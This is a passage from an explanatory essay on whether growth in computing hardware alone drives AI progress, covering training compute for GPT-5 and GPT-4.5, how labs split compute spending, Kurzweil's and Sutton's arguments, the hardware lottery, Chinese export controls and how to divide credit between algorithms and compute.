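GPT-5 therefore shows that a developer can produce a stronger model with a smaller final training run, although larger pretraining runs still helped. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow used eight Llama 3 models to estimate how benchmark scores rise with pretraining compute. GPT-4.5, which used about ten times as much compute as GPT-4, matched or slightly exceeded that trend. But post-training had become a way to improve a model with much less compute.

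OpenAI's total use of hardware grew fast even as its final training runs used less. Epoch AI estimated that the company's spending on compute for research and development would rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute than developing GPT-4.5, counting experiments. OpenAI's total computing power, including what it used to serve customers, more than quadrupled during 2025, from the equivalent of about 386,000 H100s to 1.7 million, according to Epoch AI.

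The saving was also partly temporary. Epoch AI cites an estimate that compute for reasoning training grows tenfold every four months. Starting at a hundredth of pretraining compute, it would match pretraining in eight months, and any further growth would noticeably increase total training compute. For this reason, Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to need more training compute than GPT-4.5.

In late 2026, OpenAI released the perplexity of its base models (the models before post-training), which is evidence about its pretraining, though not a figure in FLOP. Perplexity is another way of expressing loss, and a perplexity of 8 means that a model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. According to Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, perplexity differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. It began to improve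 with GPT-5.3, and the gain was large by GPT-6.2.

Zvi concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, apart from GPT-4.5's larger size. That fits the GPT-5 case well, but the measurements have problems. OpenAI acknowledges that it tested the models on only a small amount of text, and changes in tokenization may have distorted the comparison. A flat line could also hide gains in efficiency, since a smaller model that matches GPT-4's perplexity costs less to train and run.

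The flat line may not reflect a deliberate choice either. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) says that OpenAI tried and failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problems and applied two years of research at once in a model from around March 2026. gw treats this as the default explanation, not as established fact. If it is right, OpenAI relied on post-training partly because its larger pretraining runs had not worked, and the later jump came from accumulated research and unused computing power.

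### How laboratories divide their compute

Final training runs take up only a small part of what AI companies spend on compute. The earlier estimate that they made up about 10 per cent of research and development compute in 2024 covered only OpenAI. Denain and Wu added two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had disclosed their spending before going public in January 2026.

| Company | Period of spending | Compute for research and development | Share for final training runs |
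|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 – September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went to experiments, basic research, generating synthetic data, and models the companies never released. Epoch AI notes that the figures for OpenAI also exclude the trial runs it used to prepare for the final runs.

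The Chinese companies disclosed their total spending but not the cost of each training run, so Denain and Wu worked it out from the number of operations:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak throughput × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

At 25 per cent utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP on Nvidia's H800 would take 1.1 million chip-hours and cost $2.2 million. Denain and Wu consider 15 to 35 per cent utilisation and $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour likely for pretraining, and across those ranges the same run could cost from $1.2 million to $5.6 million. The shares in the table are therefore approximate.

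They also measure money rather than operations. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs, for instance while researchers fix errors or wait between runs, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the operations than of the spending.

Companies behind the leaders might need fewer experiments because they can copy what already works, but three companies are too few to settle the question. MiniMax fits this pattern, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its models. But Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and MiniMax's falls to about 12 per cent without its Hailuo video models, although that figure is a lower bound.

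According to Epoch AI, serving customers took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, a larger share than in 2024. If final training runs still took about a tenth of the half used for research, they accounted for only about 5 per cent of OpenAI's total compute.

Anthropic's division looks different. According to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), the company publicly filed its prospectus for a share sale on 26 October 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) used the accounts to estimate how it divides its spending on compute and infrastructure:

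| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers, at most | 44% | 27% |
| Free access to Claude, at most | 5% | 7% |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | 51% | 66% |

Serving costs more than doubled, but spending on training, research and internal use rose about fivefold. Serving's share was small, but Anthropic says demand exceeded its available computing power, and Tom's Hardware suggests this shortage held serving costs down.

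The largest category also mixes training with inference, because it includes the cost of running Claude inside the company. An employee's request to Claude uses chips just as a customer's does, but the company can record it as research. Anthropic describes its computing power as a single resource shared across all its work and does not disclose the split, so the accounts don't show how much went into training any particular model.

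## Does hardware growth alone drive AI progress?

In his TED talk, Kurzweil went straight from the chart of computing power to language models. The 75-quadrillion-fold rise, he said, was why nobody had large language models in 1939 "or even three years ago". He then qualified this: such models had existed three years earlier but hadn't worked very well. The chart covers only computation per dollar, so his inference needs three premises:

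1. Computing power per dollar grows steadily, whatever else happens.
2. What AI systems can do follows from the computing power available.
3. The necessary algorithms and data arrive once the power is there.

Kurzweil did not put the argument this way, and he does not seem to hold its strongest form. In his Barcelona talk of March 2025, according to the transcript in *Ray Kurzweil*, he said that the overall gain is "hardware times software" and sometimes comes to millions of quadrillions. Even one million quadrillion is about 13,000 times his figure for hardware. In the TED talk, though, he mentioned only hardware, so his listeners heard the stronger version.

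### Sutton's case for computation

In *The Bitter Lesson*, the best-known argument for the importance of computing power, the computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019) argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that make use of computation had beaten methods that rely on human knowledge of a subject. He called the falling cost of computation the "ultimate reason" for this. In his account, researchers usually work as if their computing power will stay the same, so they build in what they know about the problem. This helps at first, but then progress levels off, and a method that makes better use of growing computing power overtakes theirs.

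Sutton gave four examples. In 1997 a chess computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching through a massive number of possible moves. This dismayed researchers who had tried to program an understanding of chess. Twenty years later, a program succeeded at Go by combining search with learning from games it played against itself. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced programs designed to look for edges and simple shapes.

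Sutton's claim is about which methods work best, and it is weaker than the hardware thesis. He singled out search and learning because they keep improving as computation grows. He did not argue that computing power improves AI whatever method researchers use, and people had to invent and refine both search and learning algorithms. He wrote that computation became available and "a means was found" to use it well, a step that proponents of the hardware thesis take for granted.

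The MIT study of algorithmic progress fits Sutton's argument well, because the Transformer's advantage over older designs seems to grow with compute. But an LSTM is also a general learning method, and it performs much worse than a Transformer with the same amount of compute. Researchers who follow Sutton's advice therefore still have to find the general methods that scale best.

### Does computing power grow regardless?

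The long record supports the first premise fairly well. Computing per dollar kept growing through wars, recessions and several changes of technology. In 1965, only 26 years after the chart begins, Gordon Moore predicted that the number of components on a chip would double steadily, although Kurzweil told the TED audience that nobody was in charge of the growth in computing per dollar and that nobody knew about it for the first 40 years. Moore's prediction was about components, not calculations per dollar, but it helped to shape the later trend. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020), an essay on how computers have influenced AI research, says the prediction motivated decades of falling costs and let chipmakers count on predictable profits.

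Hooker also argues that the end of Moore's law means more computing power is no longer guaranteed. The essay estimates that developing a new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years, and that this pays off only if people will use the chip for more than three years. Companies took the risk for neural networks because these already had profitable uses. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023), a paper on the history of language research, adds that researchers can also influence chip design, since writing algorithms for a new kind of hardware helps create a market for it.

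AI progress is one of the causes of hardware growth. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes a feedback loop in which better models bring in revenue, the revenue pays for more chips, and developers use the chips to train better models. An improved algorithm that makes a model more useful can therefore increase a company's computing power a year later. Hardware growth can also meet local opposition, which led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to a report cited in the same paper.

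Even steady growth in computing per dollar would not explain what happened in Kurzweil's three years. At the average pace of his chart, computing per dollar would have risen fourfold, while the training compute of leading language models, growing fivefold a year, rises 125-fold in three years.

### Old methods on new chips

To test the second premise, we can imagine that chips had improved since 2012 but methods had not. Training AlexNet took two gaming cards five and a half days. A single H100, at the speed Meta achieved with Llama 3.1, could do the same operations in 21 minutes, but the classifier would have the same error rate. To get a better classifier, researchers would have to train a larger network or use more images, and the benefit would depend on how well the method scales.

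*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a paper by the MIT team, allows a rough estimate of how well an older language model would perform with modern computing power. The paper's LSTM was a plain version meant to represent strong practice before the Transformer, and it was trained on web text. This favors the old method, because language researchers in 2012 had neither all those refinements nor such good data. Extending the LSTM's curve to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the estimated training compute of Grok 4, gives the same loss as a modern Transformer trained with roughly 10²³ FLOP. That is about a third of GPT-3's compute, but the paper's formula suggests that GPT-3 could have reached its own loss with about that much if its model size and amount of training text had been better balanced. The LSTM would therefore predict text about as well as GPT-3 did in 2020.

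Kurzweil himself says language models were not yet working very well at that stage. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more, because it extends the LSTM curve to about five billion times the largest test. It also assumes that developers could keep the chips busy, which is harder with an LSTM.

The second premise has still held up better than some critics expected. In 2020, Hooker saw signs that larger models were bringing diminishing returns. For example, the image classifier Inception V4 has almost twice as many parameters as Inception V3 (41.1 million against 21.8 million), but is only 1.2 percentage points more accurate (80 per cent against 78.8). Hooker also cited an estimate that GPT-3 had cost more than $12 million to train, and doubted that the race to build larger models could last. Developers have since used 1,600 times as much compute as GPT-3 needed, and their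 models have become far more capable. But they also kept changing their methods, so it is unclear what more compute alone would have achieved.

Kurzweil's own forecast shows how hard it is to predict ability from speed. He told the TED audience that in 1999 he had estimated that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities, would need about a trillion calculations per second. Each of AlexNet's gaming cards could do more than that. If he meant a trillion per second per dollar, hardware would have reached that level around the end of 2025 at his chart's average pace. In either case, developers would still have to work out what program to run.

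### New methods on old chips

The reverse experiment would run today's methods on the chips of 2012. By 2019, image classifiers could match AlexNet with a 44th of the compute, so the two graphics cards that trained AlexNet could have trained one of them in about three hours.

According to Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt a 1989 network that recognised handwritten digits. He kept its original size but used a modern loss function, a modern rule for adjusting the weights, and newer techniques to stop it from memorising its examples. Its error rate fell by 60 per cent, so the network's small size had not been the only thing limiting its accuracy.

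Even a large language model might have been possible in 2012. Titan, the Oak Ridge National Laboratory machine that led the supercomputer ranking that November, had 18,688 of Nvidia's K20X chips. At 33 per cent utilisation on 32-bit numbers, they could have done the operations needed to train GPT-3 in about 150 days. Real utilisation would probably have been lower, because the chips had little memory and slow connections by today's standards. Still, the calculation suggests that sufficient hardware existed eight years before OpenAI trained GPT-3. But nobody had yet invented the Transformer or had a good reason to reserve the world's fastest computer for months to train a language model.

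The same calculation also shows the limits of better algorithms. Training Grok 4 on Titan would take about 650 years, and updating the algorithms would not help much because Grok 4 already used 2025 algorithms. The limits are even clearer in Kurzweil's 1939 example. At the speed per dollar on his chart, a billion dollars' worth of 1939 computers would take 1.4 trillion years to train GPT-3, about a hundred times the age of the universe.

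### Ideas that waited for the right machine

Hooker's essay offers the best historical evidence on the third premise. It introduces the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is not better than the alternatives.

The main example is neural networks. Researchers invented backpropagation, which calculates how each weight affects the error, in 1963 and reinvented it in 1976 and again in 1988. By 1989 they had combined it with convolutional networks, the type that AlexNet later used. But most of the field took about three decades to accept deep networks as promising, and Hooker blames the delay largely on computers that were bad at multiplying matrices.

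This shows how much hardware matters, but the algorithms existed before the hardware they needed, which is the opposite of the order in the third premise.

The type of machine also mattered, which a chart of calculations per dollar cannot show. Most of the special computers that researchers built for AI in the 1980s, including the Connection Machine and the computers of Japan's "fifth generation" project, were better suited to programs that reason with logical rules, the dominant approach to AI at the time. Chips for neural networks were too expensive to develop without a large market. GPUs solved this problem because video game players had already paid for their development.

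In 2012, Google researchers used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs. The second team had found hardware that suited the algorithm. Ordinary growth in computing per dollar can't explain such a large change in one year.

Hooker warns that specialised chips could now hold back other ideas. One example is capsule networks, which are image classifiers meant to deal better with rotated objects and with how parts form a whole. They run reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs, because much of their work is not matrix multiplication. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about text diffusion models, which are an alternative to today's language models but lack efficient hardware. Nobody knows whether either approach would have done better with chips designed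 for it, because researchers cannot rerun history with different hardware, a problem Hooker acknowledges.

### Machines that waited for an idea

In other cases, the hardware was available well before the algorithm. By Barnett's count, the inventors of the Transformer used chips with a combined peak of 85 trillion operations per second. In 2012, 54 gaming cards of the type used to train AlexNet would have provided that much. Even allowing for failed experiments, a well-funded laboratory could probably have afforded enough chips to develop the Transformer several years before 2017.

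Algorithms have improved unevenly across areas of computing, which would be surprising if new algorithms simply followed from more computing power. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues describe a survey by Sherry and Thompson of more than 100 families of algorithms, which found that many had stagnated while others had improved enormously. For problems of moderate size, 30 to 43 per cent of the families improved faster than hardware did under Moore's law. The same increasingly fast computers were available for work on every family. Some families may have stagnated because they were already close to the best possible algorithm, or because few people worked on them, but in either case faster chips were not enough to produce better algorithms.

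Better data also depended on people, who had to develop the filters behind the 12-fold saving in the Dwarkesh Podcast's experiment. More compute makes it easier to filter text, generate synthetic data and test new algorithms. The third premise is therefore partly right, because computing power makes some discoveries easier, but computing power does not determine when they happen.

### Chinese laboratories under export controls

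American export controls are closer to a real experiment. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China, though it has changed the rules several times. If progress depended on hardware alone, Chinese companies should have fallen behind roughly in proportion to the computing power they lost.

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, suggests that hardware growth alone does not drive AI progress. DeepSeek reported training the model, which has 37 billion active parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips. By the 6ND rule, which estimates six FLOP per active parameter per token, this took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is about a twelfth of the compute for Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released five months earlier, yet DeepSeek-V3 did better on most benchmarks in DeepSeek's own tests.

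Even if algorithms improved sixfold a year, five months of progress would explain only about a twofold saving. Part of the rest probably came from design, since DeepSeek used a mixture-of-experts model while Meta had deliberately kept to a simpler, dense one. Companies with similar access to published research can therefore differ greatly in how well they use their chips.

The Chinese case is an imperfect test of how much hardware matters, however, because Chinese companies had more computing power than the US export controls alone would suggest. Nvidia designed the H800 chip to comply with the first controls by slowing the links between chips, but left the speed of 16-bit arithmetic unchanged. The United States banned sales of the H800 to China in October 2023, but companies could keep the ones they already had. They could also rent chips in other countries, and smugglers have brought an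 unknown number into China.

If MiniMax used distillation, training its models on Claude's outputs as Anthropic alleges, those models also benefited from the compute used to train Claude. Both smuggling and distillation would make progress look less dependent on hardware than it is.

A shortage of money could have the opposite effect. OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development in 2024 was about 23 times what Z.ai spent in a year. If Z.ai's models are weaker, this could be because it had less money, not because American rules kept it from buying chips. However, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

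The controls may also have changed which algorithms Chinese researchers looked for, since a company with few chips has more reason to develop methods that save compute. In that case, the hardware shortage led to better algorithms. The Chinese experience is strong evidence against a fixed relationship between computing power and AI ability, but it cannot give a reliable figure for how much hardware and algorithms each contributed.

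### Dividing the credit

A simple calculation does give such figures. Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year and better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed sixfold, the central *Rosetta Stone* estimate. "Effective compute" then grows 5 × 6, or 30-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the two contributions add:

algorithms' share = ln 6 ÷ (ln 6 + ln 5) = 1.79 ÷ 3.40 ≈ 53%

Algorithms contribute 2.6 doublings a year and compute contributes 2.3. Only part of the growth in compute comes from faster chips. At a fixed 16-bit format, chip speed has grown about 1.36-fold a year, which accounts for about 9 per cent of the combined growth from algorithms and compute (ln 1.36 ÷ 3.40). The other 38 per cent contributed by compute comes mainly from using more chips, running them for longer and switching to shorter number formats.

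The table repeats the calculation for other rates of algorithmic progress. The rates of 1 and 50 are the lowest and highest in the *Rosetta Stone* range. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists all the others except 6. It takes the rates of 1.5 for small models and 2.5 for the largest ones from the MIT study.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Algorithms' share | Compute's share | Part of compute's share due to faster chips |
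|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 0% | 100% | 19% |
| 1.5× | 20% | 80% | 15% |
| 2.5× | 36% | 64% | 12% |
| 3× | 41% | 59% | 11% |
| 6× | 53% | 47% | 9% |
| 10× | 59% | 41% | 8% |
| 50× | 71% | 29% | 6% |

Algorithms contribute more than compute if they improve more than fivefold a year, and published estimates fall on both sides of that threshold. The figure for faster chips varies much less. It would be higher if shorter number formats and the other changes behind Dally's 5,000-fold gain in 12 years were counted as chip improvements. That gain is about twofold a year, which would raise the chips' share in the central case to 21 per cent, though Dally's figure is a generous measure of chip progress.

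Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues made a similar comparison for 2014 to 2023. They estimated that physical compute grew about a million-fold and that algorithms added a 22,000-fold gain, which multiply to a 22-billion-fold increase. Compute accounts for 58 per cent of that increase on a logarithmic scale.

### Why the shares can mislead

These percentages assume that each factor would have grown just as much without the other. An experiment outside machine learning shows what can happen when two factors help each other. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, tested SAT solvers, programs that look for a combination of true and false values that makes a logical formula true. They ran three solvers dating from 1996 to 2003 and three dating from 2016 to 2019 on both a 1999 computer and a 2019 one. Each solver had 15 minutes per problem for 200 problems. The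 table gives the average number solved.

| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers | 53 | 80 |
| New solvers | 94 | 191 |

Running the old solvers on the new computer added 27 solved problems, and running the new solvers on the old computer added 41. Running the new solvers on the new computer added 138, which is 70 more than those two gains combined. Those 70 problems required both upgrades, so they can't be credited to hardware or software alone.

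Hardware's share therefore depends on which change is counted first. Hardware accounts for 27 of the 138 extra problems (20 per cent) if the computer changes first, and 97 (70 per cent) if the solvers change first. The average of the two shares, 45 per cent, is called the Shapley value. It is a reasonable way to share credit, but it doesn't show that half of the improvement came from combining the two changes.

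The gain from the new computer varied even more between individual solvers. Grasp, the oldest, solved 73 problems on the old computer and only 76 on the new one, while another old solver, siege, went from 37 to 93. MapleSat19, which had won a 2019 competition, solved 195 problems on the new computer but only 77 on the old one. Fichte and colleagues suspect that its developers had tuned it for modern hardware. Overall, they concluded that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware in their field.

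Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues also used Shapley values to estimate how much algorithms contributed to the improvement in text prediction from one language model to another. They attributed 41 per cent of the improvement from a 2012 network to a 2016 LSTM to algorithms, but only 7 per cent of the improvement from a 2018 Transformer to GPT-3. In their earlier study of image classifiers, Erdil and Besiroglu attributed 25 to 70 per cent to algorithms. Algorithms' estimated share therefore varies with the task and the period, even when the method is the same.

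In AI, compute and algorithms also depend on each other. Some algorithms save more as compute grows, so part of what the sixfold estimate counts as algorithmic progress may be due to compute. Better algorithms also attract money for more chips, so part of the fivefold growth in compute may be due to algorithms. The 53 per cent share for algorithms therefore does not mean that AI would have progressed at 53 per cent of its actual pace if compute had stayed the same.

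### Necessary, sufficient or largest

Growth in computing power was necessary for today's AI. No known algorithm could have produced a modern language model on the computers of 1939, and even the fastest machine of 2012 would have needed centuries to train the largest models of 2025. Developers could sometimes have used more old chips instead of faster ones, but for the largest models this would soon have become impractical. Training Grok 4 in 100 days would take about 45 million K20X chips. At roughly 250 watts each, they would draw about 11 gigawatts, more than the 9 gigawatts that Pilz and colleagues projected for the leading supercomputer of 2030.

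Hardware growth alone was not enough to drive AI progress. Faster chips do not improve a fixed program's answers, and older language model designs would probably have made poor use of the extra computing power. GPT-5 also seems to have surpassed GPT-4.5 at many tasks with less training compute. Kurzweil's later formula, hardware times software, describes the history better than his TED talk did.

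Whether hardware was the largest contributor to AI progress depends on what counts as hardware. Faster chips at a fixed number format account for less than a fifth of the growth at every rate in the table, but total training compute may have been the largest contributor. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues credit compute and larger datasets with most of the improvement in text prediction up to 2023. For more recent years, estimates of algorithmic progress are too uncertain to tell whether compute contributed the most. Even if it did, much of its growth came from developers buying more chips and running them for longer.
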